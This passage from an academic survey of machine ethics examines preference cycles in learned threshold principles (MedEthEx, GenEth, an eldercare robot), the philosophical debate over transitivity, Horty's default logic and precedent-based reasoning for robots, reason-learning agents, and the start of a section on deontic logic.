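Each difference on the right meets one clause exactly, and none of the reversed differences meets any. So a is strictly preferable to b, b to c, and c to a. In each comparison, the preferred action is better on two duties by one point and worse on the third by two points. If an ethicist judged these three pairs this way, the principle would be complete and consistent with respect to the cases. Any other principle that fitted the cases would contain the same cycle.

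GenEth's check for contradictions would not detect the cycle, because it flags identical cases with opposite verdicts and these three cases are all different. The cases need not involve the same actions, so an ethicist could judge them as separate dilemmas, months apart. The cycle would appear only when a robot had to choose among a, b and c.

Suppose the robot looks for its best action by keeping the winner of each comparison and testing it against the next action in the list. The last action in the list then always wins. With the list a, b, c, the robot keeps a and then replaces it with c. With b, c, a it ends with a, and with c, a, b it ends with b.

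MedEthEx's training cases imply a cycle of this kind. In the antibiotic case, trying again scores (2, 2, −1) and accepting the refusal scores (−2, −2, 2). Suppose a designer adds a compromise, such as accepting the refusal tonight and asking again in the morning, and scores it (0, 0, 1).

| Comparison | Differences | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Try again over compromise | (2, 2, −2) | Same as the chemotherapy case |
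| Compromise over accept | (2, 2, −1) | Better than the chemotherapy case on autonomy, equal otherwise |
| Accept over try again | (−4, −4, 3) | Same as the antibiotic case |

None of the three holds in reverse. Every threshold principle that fits the chemotherapy and antibiotic cases has this cycle, so it does not result from the particular clauses that were learned. These two cases also showed most clearly why linear weights fail on MedEthEx's scale. The program offers only two options, so the cycle never arises. The program's definitions would also have to change to allow the compromise, because a score of 1 on autonomy currently means that the patient's decision is not fully autonomous.

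Changing the scale removes this cycle. If respecting a fully autonomous refusal scores 8 and the weights are 4, 2 and 3, accepting the refusal totals 12, trying again 9 and the compromise 3. A sum gives each action one number, so ranking actions by their totals can't produce a cycle.

### The eldercare robot's ranking

The eldercare robot has to rank six actions on seven duties. Liao and colleagues take its ten clauses from the paper in which Anderson and colleagues present the robot. The thresholds are as follows:

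| | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| u2 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| u7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
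| u9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u10 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

"Interaction" stands for the duty to minimise non-interaction, and "immobility" for the duty to prevent persistent immobility.

In the situation where the patient has refused medication and the battery is full, the robot's scores produce a strict order: warn, notify, seek a task, charge, engage, remind. Each action beats the next one for these reasons:

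| Comparison | Differences other than 0 | Clauses met |
|---|---|---|
| Warn over notify | Autonomy 1 | u3, u5 |
| Notify over seek a task | Readiness 1, harm 2, good −2, autonomy −2 | u7 |
| Seek a task over charge | Readiness −2, good 2 | u4 |
| Charge over engage | Readiness 2 | u5 |
| Engage over remind | Commitments 1 | u5, u8 |

The other ten pairs agree with this order, and no pair of actions satisfies the principle in both directions, so for these scores sorting works as the Andersons intended.

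Liao and colleagues say that both u5 and u8 rank charging above engaging. Only u5 does, because u8 requires a gain of at least 1 on honouring commitments and both actions score 0 on that duty. The error doesn't change the order, but a robot that cited u8 to explain its choice would be telling its overseer that charging its battery honours a commitment better than engaging the patient does.

Liao and colleagues then change the situation so that the battery is low and faulty. Charging now scores 2 on readiness, and they report that the comparisons among the leading actions are the same as before. But charging now also beats seeking a task under u9, because it is better by 3 on readiness and worse by 2 on doing good, which meets u9 exactly. Seeking a task still beats charging under u4, which tolerates a readiness loss of up to 3, so the two actions tie. The robot still warns the patient first,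 so its behaviour doesn't change. With the same scores and no medication problem, however, it would have no ethical reason to charge a low battery instead of seeking a task.

### The ranking as an argument graph

Sorting yields an action without a reason for it. To supply reasons, Liao and colleagues translate the comparisons into assumption-based argumentation. In this formalism, arguments rest on assumptions, and one argument attacks another by concluding the opposite of something the other assumes. Here, the assumptions are that particular actions have acceptable scores. There are two kinds of rule, for example:

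```
warn ← acceptable(warn)
not acceptable(charge) ← u7 ∧ acceptable(warn)
```

The first kind of rule recommends an action if its scores are acceptable. Liao and colleagues write one for each action that satisfies at least one duty, which excludes reminding and engaging in the original situation. The second kind records that one action is preferable to another under some clause. The four remaining actions form six pairs, so there are four rules of the first kind and six of the second. Each rule produces one argument.

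In the resulting graph, the argument from warning and u7 attacks the argument for charging. The argument from warning and u5 attacks the argument for notifying, along with every other argument that assumes notifying is acceptable. Nothing attacks the arguments that rest on warning, because no clause makes another action preferable to warning. The accepted set therefore contains the argument for warning and the three arguments from warning against charging, notifying and seeking a task. This set is a stable extension because its four arguments don't attack one another and together they attack every argument outside it.

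The graph can show why the robot rejected an action. The robot rejected charging because warning prevents some harm, while charging violates the duty to minimise harm, and clause u7 lets that gain outweigh the loss of autonomy. The explanation doesn't trace the clause back to the cases that produced it, which Liao and colleagues leave to future work.

They also prove that an action can come first in an ordering exactly when some acceptable set of arguments supports it. The proof assumes that the first action in an ordering is at least as good as every later one. Transitivity would guarantee this, but comparing only neighbouring actions does not. If a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, then each action in the list a, b, c beats the next, but a is worse than c. The corresponding graph has no stable extension, because every argument has an attacker and no set of arguments can defend itself.

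*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to resolve such cycles by giving each attack a weight and letting the user set an "inconsistency budget", the total weight of attacks that the system may ignore. In the paper's example, a attacks b with weight 2, b attacks c with weight 1, and c attacks a with weight 4. Without a budget, there is no stable extension. With a budget of 1, the system can ignore b's attack on c, so c defeats a. The system also accepts b, because its only attacker, a, is defeated. A robot that needs a single action should take c, which now has no attackers.

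For a learned principle, this would mean giving up the weakest preference in a cycle, and someone would have to say which is weakest. Baldi and colleagues attach weights to facts about the case instead of ranking the ethical principles in advance. In their version of the medication dilemma, the risk to the patient has weight 7 and the strength of the refusal has weight 9. The system slightly favours not giving the medication and leaves the decision to a person. For cases that ethicists have judged, the weight could be the share of them who agreed with each verdict.

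### Finding the faults before the robot does

A designer can find many of these faults by adding thresholds. Two clauses can conflict if some combination of differences meets one clause and the same differences with their signs reversed meet the other. On each duty, the difference must then be at least the first clause's threshold, u, and at most the negative of the second clause's threshold, −v. Such a difference exists exactly when u + v ≤ 0. So a designer can add the two clauses' thresholds for each duty, using the lowest value for any inactive threshold. If no total is positive, the clauses can conflict. The test also applies to a clause paired with itself.

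| Principle | Clauses | Pairings | Pairings that can conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Driving, six cases | 5 | 15 | 11 |
| Eldercare | 10 | 55 | 3 |

The eldercare principle does best because most of its clauses allow little or no loss on several duties. One of its three conflicts is between u4 and u9, which together cause the tie between charging and seeking a task.

In MedEthEx, the clause for preventing any harm can conflict with the clause for a large benefit. If one action prevents moderate harm, another brings a large benefit, and they are equal on autonomy, the principle ranks each as preferable to the other. In the dilemma about refusing treatment, harm and benefit never favour different options, so the training cases couldn't show which matters more. This further weakens the claim that the learned principle supports Ross's view that non-maleficence is the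 stronger duty.

Violations of dominance are easier to spot. They occur when a clause has at least one negative threshold and no positive ones. Each of the three principles has exactly one such clause. In the eldercare principle, it is u5, which makes an action preferable even if it is one point worse on readiness and equal on everything else.

The addition test extends to three clauses. If the thresholds for each duty add up to 0 or less, there are three actions that form a loop. Adding u1 to u10 twice passes this test, and the loop turns out to be strict. Suppose a patient has been in bed for a long time, and three of the robot's options score as follows, with 0 on the other duties:

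| | Harm | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist that he get up | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Help him rest, as he asks | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Insisting beats helping him rest, because it scores 2 higher on immobility and u1 allows the losses on harm and autonomy. Under u10, helping him rest beats waiting, because it prevents some harm and scores only 1 lower on immobility. Waiting beats insisting for the same reason. No clause supports any of the reverse comparisons.

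Liao and colleagues' translation would hide this cycle. It has no rule for an action that satisfies no duty, on the grounds that such an action is less preferable from the start, so waiting would be left out. Insisting would then rank first, although the principle ranks waiting above it.

The addition test shows that a loop exists, but not whether some comparison in the loop also holds in reverse. For small principles, a program can check every ordered triple of actions. MedEthEx has five possible scores for harm, five for benefit and three for autonomy, which makes 75 actions and 421,875 ordered triples. An ordinary computer can check them almost instantly. Seven duties with five scores each would give 78,125 actions and about 480 trillion triples, which is too many to list.

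A constraint solver avoids listing them. It searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions and can often rule out large groups of values at once. The conditions for a strict three-action cycle are short:

```
p(a, b) ∧ p(b, c) ∧ p(c, a) ∧ ¬p(b, a) ∧ ¬p(c, b) ∧ ¬p(a, c)
```

The symbol ¬ means "not". The solver's unknowns are the scores of a, b and c. If it finds a solution, the designer has an example to show an ethicist. If it proves there is none, the principle has no strict cycle of three actions for any scores in the allowed range. Clingo, the solver that Baldi and colleagues use for their argument graphs, could run this search. Longer cycles need separate searches, because a principle that allows ties can have a cycle of four actions but none of three.

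A robot can also check the ordering each time it makes a decision. Six actions give only 30 ordered pairs to test. If the robot finds a strict cycle among its leading options, it can ask a person instead of letting the sorting routine choose.

### Must "better than" be transitive?

An ethicist shown a cycle might stand by all three verdicts, and some philosophers think that could be correct. Stuart Rachels, in *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than* (1998), and Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), argue that "all things considered better than" is not transitive.

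Their best-known argument uses a long series of pains. The first is a fairly short period of agony. Each later pain is slightly milder than the one before but lasts many times longer, and most people judge it to be worse. The last pain is a mild ache that lasts for an immense time, but most people judge the agony to be worse than the ache, however long the ache lasts. If all these judgments are right, each later pain is worse than the one before it, yet the last is better than the first.

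Temkin's explanation is that different considerations can matter in different comparisons. Duration determines which of two pains is worse when they are almost equally intense, but it hardly counts when one is agony and the other is an ache. Threshold principles also work this way. In the eldercare cycle, the comparison between insisting and helping the patient rest depends on immobility, and the other two comparisons depend on harm.

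John Broome rejects this conclusion. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), he argues that transitivity is part of the meaning of every comparative. If one tower is taller than a second and the second is taller than a third, the first must be taller than the third, and the same goes for "heavier" and "better". On his view, if judgments form a cycle, at least one of them must be false. He distrusts the intuitions about immense durations because people have no experience of them and are bad at imagining them.

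The comparison with height is not decisive, because height is a single quantity and the question is whether overall goodness resembles one. Someone who accepts Temkin's explanation will say that the analogy assumes the answer. But Broome's doubts about the intuitions don't depend on grammar. They are especially strong for the series of pains and weaker for the eldercare cycle, which involves only small differences between familiar options.

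Broome also has a reply to cycles that seem reasonable. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he describes Maurice, who would choose visiting Rome over mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. Maurice would choose staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, but he would choose mountaineering over staying at home because he thinks staying would be cowardly. Broome replies that staying at home when Maurice could have gone to Rome and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering may be different options. If so, there are four options and his preferences don't form a cycle.

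MedEthEx needs something like this distinction because an action's beneficence score depends on the alternative. With three options, the same action could score differently in each comparison. But anyone could excuse any inconsistency by drawing such distinctions, just as they could by adding features in GenEth. Broome therefore counts two options as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

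The dispute affects what a designer should do with a cycle. If Broome is right, any cycle a solver finds in the judged cases comes from a mistake, and the ethicist should correct a verdict or a score. If Rachels and Temkin are right, the verdicts may all be correct, and the robot needs a further rule for choosing among options that each lose to another. A sorting routine is unsuitable in either case, because its answer depends on the order of the list. A robot that compares its current action with one alternative at a time has a worse problem, since it could keep switching forever because its principle ranks each new action above the last.

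### Differences too small to count

A milder failure of transitivity is easier to accept. In 1956, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce imagined a person who prefers coffee with one lump of sugar to coffee with five. Someone prepares 401 cups, each containing a hundredth of a lump more sugar than the last. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but isn't indifferent between the first and the last. Luce called this kind of preference a semiorder. In its simplest form, each option has a value u, and one option is preferable to another only if the gap exceeds a fixed margin δ:

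```
a is preferable to b  if  u(a) − u(b) > δ
```

Strict preference is transitive in a semiorder, but indifference is not. The actions x, y and z from GenEth's first two driving cases fit this pattern after Liao and colleagues' repair. Lane and autonomy both rise by one point from each action to the next. A gap of one point produces a tie and a gap of two produces a strict preference, so δ is 1. If the scores are rough estimates, treating one-point gaps as ties may be better than acting on them.

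A robot can choose sensibly from a semiorder without ranking every action. It only needs an action to which no other is strictly preferable, and there is always one if the strict preferences contain no cycle. Sorting actions into groups of equals, however, requires full transitivity.

Semiorders can give way to cycles when a principle considers several duties in turn. In 1969, Amos Tversky studied rules that decide on the most important feature if the difference is large enough and otherwise move on to the next feature. He showed that such rules can produce cycles, and that some people choose in cycles under conditions designed to encourage their use. The eldercare cycle has this structure. Immobility decides a comparison when the difference is 2, but harm decides it when the difference is only 1. Two comparisons decided by harm can therefore add up to a difference of 2 on immobility, which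 decides the third comparison the other way.

A designer can avoid this by setting limits on each action's score instead of on the differences between scores. For example, the robot could first rank actions that score at least 0 on immobility above those that score less, and then use harm to rank the actions within each group. Waiting would come first, insisting second and helping the patient rest third. Each action has a fixed place in this order, so no cycle is possible. But the limit is sharp, so an action that scores −1 on immobility ranks below one that scores 0, however much harm it would prevent.

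## Priority orders among reasons, and reasoning from precedents

A threshold principle depends on how much better one action is than another on each duty. The main alternative ranks the reasons themselves, without these measurements. For instance, an accident victim's need for help outranks a promise to meet a friend. The philosopher John Horty developed a well-known formal version of this approach. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, he observes that people usually deliberate by citing reasons, not by calculating utilities or deducing conclusions from axioms. He proposes that default rules provide these reasons and that the logic of default rules explains how the reasons support conclusions.

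### Default rules and their priorities

A default rule supports a conclusion unless a stronger or disabling reason applies. For example, the default rule "Birds fly" supports the conclusion that Tweety flies if Tweety is a bird, but a stronger rule about penguins supports the opposite conclusion if Tweety is also a penguin.

A default theory consists of facts, default rules and a priority order. The order may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Ross's case of the promise and the accident needs only two rules:

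```
Facts:     promised, accident
r1:        promised → meet
r2:        accident → ¬meet
Priority:  r1 < r2
```

Here, ¬meet means missing the appointment in order to help the victims, and r1 < r2 means that r2 is the stronger rule.

Horty calls any set of rules that a reasoner might rely on a scenario. To find the right one, he gives each rule a status relative to the scenario:

- **Triggered:** the facts and the scenario's conclusions establish the rule's premise.
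- **Conflicted:** the facts and the scenario's conclusions imply that the rule's conclusion is false.
- **Defeated:** a stronger triggered rule supports a contrary conclusion.
- **Binding:** the rule is triggered, and it is neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. Two rules allow four scenarios, and both rules are triggered in all of them:

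| Scenario | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | r1 | r2 | No |
| r1 | r2 | r1 | None | No |
| r2 | r1 | r1 | r2 | Yes |
| r1 and r2 | r1, r2 | r1 | None | No |

The only stable scenario contains r2, so the agent should help the victims. The promise is still a reason, because Horty defines a reason as the premise of a triggered rule, and r1 is triggered even though r2 defeats it. This matches Ross's view of overridden duties. A robot could use its list of defeated rules to work out whom it owes an apology.

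The rule A → A forms a stable scenario by itself, because its conclusion establishes its own premise. To rule out this circularity, Horty also requires the reasoning to start from the facts. He calls a scenario that meets both conditions "proper".

Some theories have no proper scenario. Suppose a care robot has a reason to enter a patient's room, but entering would wake the patient. A designer might write the second consideration as a stronger rule, enter → ¬enter. If the robot doesn't plan to enter, only the reason to enter is triggered, so it should enter. Once it plans to enter, the stronger rule defeats that reason. The designer can avoid the loop by using the premise "entering would wake the patient", which is true whether or not the robot enters.

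### When two reasons tie

If neither r1 nor r2 has priority, neither defeats the other, so the scenario with only r1 and the scenario with only r2 are both proper. Horty describes three ways the agent can respond. It can pick either scenario. It can treat the conclusion of each scenario as something it ought to do, which here gives it two conflicting obligations. Or it can accept only what follows in every proper scenario, in which case it draws no conclusion here about whether to keep the appointment.

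The last response is the most popular among logicians, but it also has a problem. Horty imagines a man whose parents have half a million dollars each, and who should put down a deposit on a yacht only if he will inherit at least that much. His brother says their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to the man. His sister says their mother is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to the man. The reports contradict each other, but the man inherits half a million on either one. Accepting whatever follows in every scenario would mean putting down the deposit, although both reports could be wrong. A robot that receives conflicting reports about an emergency could make the same mistake.

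### Priorities that depend on the case

So far the priority between the promise and the accident has been fixed. But the promise may matter more if paramedics are already treating the victims. Horty allows for this by making priorities something that default rules can support:

```
r3:  (always) → r1 < r2
r4:  paramedics_present → r2 < r1
r5:  (always) → r3 < r4
```

Normally, r3 gives the accident priority over the promise. When paramedics are present, r4 supports the opposite priority, and r5 resolves the conflict in favour of r4. The only proper scenario then contains r1, r4 and r5, and the agent keeps the appointment.

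A threshold system could account for the presence of paramedics only by lowering the harm score before applying the principle. Here the exception is part of the rules, where a reader can find it. The drawback is that someone has to write a rule for each kind of circumstance that changes a priority.

### Disabling a reason

Sometimes a reason loses its force without anything outweighing it. Horty takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which Colin must decide whether to send his son to a private school. The school offers a good education, but choosing it would undermine support for public education. Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests. The promise excludes the point about public education from his deliberation, but doesn't itself count for or against the school.

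Horty represents exclusion with a predicate, Out. If a scenario supports Out(r), rule r cannot be triggered in it. This also gives a way to represent Jonathan Dancy's example of illegality, which usually counts against an act but can count for it when the law intrudes on private life:

```
s1:  illegal → ¬act
s2:  illegal ∧ intrusive_law → act
s3:  intrusive_law → Out(s1)
```

If the act is illegal and the law is legitimate, only s1 is triggered. If the law is intrusive, s3 excludes s1, and the illegality becomes part of the reason for acting. A threshold principle with a single duty to obey the law can't reproduce this reversal.

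Dancy goes further, arguing from such reversals to particularism, the view that morality does not depend on general principles. Horty applies his theory to this argument in *Reasons as Defaults*, first published as an article in 2007. The three rules above show a gap in the argument, since illegality can count for an action in one case and against it in another even though every rule is general. In *Particularism and Default Reasons*, Vayrynen (2004) examines a proposal that particularists accept default reasons based on expectations about what is normal. He replies that the generality of such reasons would then depend on how the world happens to be, so they cannot support particularism alone.

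A particularist can answer that the list of exceptions has no end, and three rules for one example don't refute that. The worry is practical for a machine, because it will apply s1 to every illegal act until someone supplies the exception.

Several philosophers, including Dancy, treat exclusion as the extreme case of weakening a reason. Horty once modelled it this way, by giving the excluded rule a priority below some threshold. He now objects that any weaker rule would then be excluded too. Suppose a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel orders him to ignore the major. The captain's order is weaker than the major's, but it should still stand. The weights that Alcaraz and colleagues use avoid this problem, because an undercutter affects only the reason it targets.

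Horty's theory also lets a weaker rule exclude a stronger one. He thinks this is sometimes right, but it would be dangerous if a visitor's casual request could exclude a robot's rule about emergencies. He tentatively suggests protecting such a rule by adding "this rule is not excluded" to its conclusion. The rule then directly contradicts any rule that would exclude it, and the stronger of the two prevails.

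Answer set programming, the language that Dyoub and colleagues used for their chatbot, offers another way to write rules with exceptions:

```
help ← accident ∧ not paramedics_present
meet ← promised ∧ not help
```

The program concludes that the agent should help if there has been an accident and nothing shows that paramedics are present. It concludes that the agent should keep the appointment only if it can't derive that the agent should help. These conditions encode the priority, so the program doesn't state it separately. To represent a tie, a programmer can give each rule the condition that the other's conclusion does not hold. The solver then returns two answer sets, one for each action, much as a default theory has two proper scenarios.

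### Decided cases as priorities

Someone still has to supply the priorities, and Horty found a model for this in the common law, where judges' decisions constrain later courts. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, he compares two accounts of how this works and proves them equivalent. In the first, courts create and modify rules. He prefers the second, in which courts gradually build up a shared priority order among reasons, and calls it the reason model in *The logic of precedent* (2025).

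A case in this model lists the reasons on each side, the outcome and the reason the court gave for it. The decision shows that the stated reason, alone or combined with any further reasons on its side, outweighs the opposing reasons in that case, separately or together.

A collection of cases, or case base, is inconsistent if it implies both that one set of reasons outweighs another and that the second outweighs the first. This happens exactly when two cases have opposite outcomes and each contains the other's deciding reason. A court may decide a new case for either side, as long as the decision keeps the case base consistent.

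Suppose a robot childminder has to decide whether to stop what a child is doing. Risk of injury and a rule set by the parents count for stopping it. Fun and learning count for allowing it. The parents have decided the first two of these cases:

| Case | For stopping | For allowing | Decision | Resulting priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jumping off a wall | Risk | Fun | Stop, because of the risk | Fun < risk |
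| 2. Baking after bedtime | Rule | Fun, learning | Allow, because of the learning | Rule < learning |
| 3. Learning to climb a tree | Risk | Fun, learning | Open | None yet |

If the parents had also forbidden jumping off the wall, the robot would still have to stop the child. Allowing the jump because it is fun would mean that fun outweighs risk, which contradicts case 1.

In case 3, the robot could stop the child because of the risk, since case 2 involved no risk and so doesn't rule this out. The robot could also let the child climb because of the learning, which was absent from case 1. It could not give fun as its only reason for letting the child climb, because case 1 settled that fun doesn't outweigh risk. The precedents therefore allow either outcome but restrict the reasons the robot can give for it.

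Suppose the parents let the child climb because of the learning. Learning now outweighs risk, and it already outweighed the parents' rule because of case 2. The robot may still stop a later activity that is both risky and forbidden, as long as it cites both reasons together, because no precedent shows that learning outweighs the combination. In a default theory, by contrast, each rule competes separately, so two weaker reasons cannot combine to defeat a stronger one unless a designer adds a rule for the combination.

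If a case base is consistent, a court always has a permissible decision. If it had none, stopping the child, citing every available reason to do so, would conflict with one earlier case, and allowing the activity, citing every available reason to do so, would conflict with another. Each of those cases would then contain the other's deciding reason, so the case base would already have been inconsistent.

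### Case law for machines

Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed in 2022 that machines could acquire ethical knowledge this way. Canavotto's *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023) describes the approach as piecemeal, distributed and responsive to particular circumstances, and discusses a robot childminder as a possible application. Different people can decide different cases as they arise, without anyone having to write a complete set of priorities in advance, and the consistency requirement keeps their decisions compatible.

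The order of the decisions matters, however. If one parent decides case 3 because of the learning, the other can no longer stop a similar climb because of the risk alone. If the other parent had decided first, the risk would have taken priority over the learning. Horty justifies precedent in law partly by its value for social coordination, and members of a household also benefit from a robot that treats similar cases alike. These benefits are a reason to follow an earlier decision, but they do not show that the decision was right.

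*Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics* (Ruhr University Bochum, 2026) responds to this difference between law and ethics. Existing formal models focus on whether precedents force a decision in a new case. According to this work, precedents in ethics instead support arguments that other arguments can defeat. Its model generates these arguments with a sequent calculus, a system of rules for deriving conclusions from premises. It then uses argument graphs, like those Liao and colleagues built for the eldercare robot, to work out which arguments to accept.

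On this approach, the parents' decision about the wall would create a presumption that the robot should stop similar jumps. If the parents later realised they had been overcautious, they could argue against the presumption without deleting the case. This suits moral judgments, which people often revise, but it weakens the guarantee that earlier decisions will control later ones. A hospital might accept a weaker guarantee for a robot's advice about visiting hours but not for decisions about medication.

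Finding an inconsistency also doesn't show which judgment to give up. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* points out that most ethicists who defend reasoning from cases say little about how they resolve inconsistencies. In a case base, the options are to withdraw a decision, change its stated reason, or add a fact that distinguishes the two cases.

Horty is also working with the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis on AXAIS, a project funded by the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF). They aim to translate large bodies of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

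### Agents that learn their reasons

Some researchers have put Horty's default theories inside agents that learn from correction. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built such an agent for a simulated delivery task, using reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions. The agent must carry a package across a narrow bridge, where it may collide with people and push them into the river. People can also fall in by accident, and they drown after a short time unless the agent rescues them.

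The agent starts without the relevant moral rules. If it ignores a drowning person, a moral judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds a default rule that if people are in the water, it has an obligation to rescue them. It can learn in the same way that it should not push people off the bridge, and which of the two obligations has priority when it cannot meet both.

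Dargasz's design handles the two obligations with different methods. The duty not to push anyone is a constraint, which shielding can enforce by blocking forbidden actions before the agent takes them. Rescuing someone is a task with many steps, so the agent needs a trained policy for it.

In the first experiments, the prototype learned its rules from the judge's feedback and followed the obligations it inferred from them. Dargasz also compared it with an approach that gives the agent separate moral and practical rewards, and concluded that the results supported the reason-based design. But the judge was a rule-based program, so the experiments show only that the agent can recover rules that someone has already written. They don't show whether it can learn from people who give incomplete or conflicting feedback.

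A priority order alone also doesn't account for how many people are at risk or how likely each rescue is to succeed. In the bridge example, if rescue has priority, the agent may push one person into the river to reach another who is drowning, which Dargasz considers arguably justifiable. The person it pushes is then in danger too. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and probabilities as a problem for the framework and suggests that future work use expected outcomes to set priorities.

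*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) generalises this design to agents of almost any kind, including language models. GRACE has three modules. A moral module uses a default theory to work out which types of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action of a permissible type. A guard checks that action and can block it. A moral advisor, either a person or a committee, corrects mistakes by stating what the agent should have done and why.

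Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical AI therapist. It starts with two rules, of which the second is stronger:

```
t1:  private information → protect it
t2:  patient's wish → follow it
```

A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so t1 is triggered, and protecting it is the only type of action the moral module permits. The system can't alert anyone effectively without revealing where he is, so it does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds a rule:

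```
t3:  foreseeable harm → report it
```

It also gives t3 priority over every rule that was triggered in the criticised case, which here is only t1.

The patient then sends the same message and asks the system not to intervene. This triggers all three rules. The priority of t3 over t1 settles the conflict about his location, but nothing ranks t3 against t2. The moral module therefore permits either reporting the risk or following the patient's wish, and the decision-making module chooses between them. That choice might depend on how real the danger is or how likely an intervention is to succeed, but it might also depend on the module's own practical goals. This leaves the most serious question in the example to the module whose reasoning is hardest to inspect. A designer could instead have the system refer unresolved conflicts to the advisor when there is time.

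Because t3 defeats t1, the example also has the odd result that the system is no longer required to protect the patient's location, even if it decides not to report the risk. The justification for revealing his location is then gone, but the guard has no rule left to stop the system from disclosing it to someone else.

Jahn and colleagues report no measurements of GRACE's performance. They refer to two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are developing a full version. They plan to measure how much moral guidance reduces the agent's performance on its main task, how reliably the agent follows its norms, and how well it learns from human overseers.

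One correction can also generalise too far. Correcting the therapist's first mistake ranks any foreseeable harm above any private information, however slight the harm or sensitive the information. If the advisor later objected to a disclosure made to prevent a trivial harm, the same procedure would give t1 priority over t3. A strict order cannot contain both priorities, so someone would have to add a distinction, such as one between serious and trivial harm.

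### Two tests of consistency

GenEth and a case base are both used to find conflicts among judgments, but they take different inputs. GenEth takes duty scores and a verdict from an ethicist. A case base needs no scores, but it needs the reason for each verdict. The four cases used to train MedEthEx illustrate the effect of this difference.

With only "benefit" and "the patient's wish" as reasons, two of these cases conflict. The verdict on the virus implies that the wish outweighs the benefit of treatment, and the verdict on the facial growth implies the reverse. MedEthEx had no such conflict because its scores distinguish moderate benefits from large ones. The case base needs "large benefit" as a further reason, much as GenEth needed a wider scale for the medication reminders. Severe harm and full autonomy get their own entries too:

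| Case | For trying again | For accepting | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Harm, severe harm, benefit, large benefit | Wish, full autonomy | Full autonomy |
| Virus | Benefit | Wish | Wish |
| Chemotherapy | Harm, benefit | Wish | Harm and benefit together |
| Facial growth | Benefit, large benefit | Wish | Large benefit |

These precedents are consistent and settle 16 of the 18 possible cases. The two they leave open are the same two in which MedEthEx's learning program had to guess. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous, and there is harm at stake but no benefit. MedEthEx's principle gives a verdict on both without marking either as a guess, whereas the case base shows that both are undecided.

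The ethicist could close this gap without judging another case. If the deciding reason for the chemotherapy patient is harm alone, the precedents require trying again in both open cases. They would also conflict with a later verdict that accepted a refusal when only moderate harm was at stake. GenEth's check would miss this conflict because the two verdicts are compatible and it has no record of the reason for the earlier one. These benefits depend on ethicists stating their reasons accurately. An ethicist who cites harm without considering whether it would have been enough alone will commit the system to a view they may not hold.

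Magnitudes are harder to handle with a case base than with a threshold learner, because a case base needs a separate reason for every morally important difference in degree, while a threshold learner can place a cut-off anywhere on an existing scale. The last chapter of Horty's *The logic of precedent* is about dimensions and magnitudes.

Neither test rules out cycles. A threshold learner can fit a cycle of three judgments, while in a case base about a single yes-or-no question, the shortest cycle that passes the test has four steps. Suppose that, in four separate cases with only two reasons each, risk outweighs fun, learning outweighs risk, the parents' rule outweighs learning, and fun outweighs the rule. No two of these cases contain each other's deciding reasons, so the case base is consistent. If all four reasons then arise together, the precedents don't favor either choice, and the robot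 may stop the child or allow the activity as long as it cites both reasons on the side it chooses.

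## Logics of obligation and the problem of conflicting duties

The default rules and precedents described so far contain no symbol for "ought". They lead to an action, which the reader takes to be what the agent ought to do. Deontic logic adds a symbol for "ought" and studies what follows from sentences that contain it. Logicians write O A for "A is obligatory". A is permissible (P A) if its negation is not obligatory, and forbidden if its negation is obligatory.

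The best-known system is standard deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it as ordinary logic plus two axioms and one rule. Here, A → B means "if A, then B".

```
K:     O(A → B) → (O A → O B)
D:     O A → ¬O¬A
Rule:  if A is a theorem, so is O A
```

These formulas describe possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Relative to each world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory is true in them. O A is true if A is true in every acceptable world, and P A is true if A is true in at least one. Axiom D is valid because there must always be at least one acceptable world. If A and ¬A were both obligatory, both would be true in that world, which is impossible.

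Ross's example of the promise and the accident leads to a contradiction in three lines:

```
1. O meet       because of the promise
2. O¬meet       because of the accident
3. ¬O¬meet      from line 1, by D
```

Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Standard deontic logic therefore cannot describe a situation in which both duties hold.

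### Dropping D, or keeping two kinds of duty

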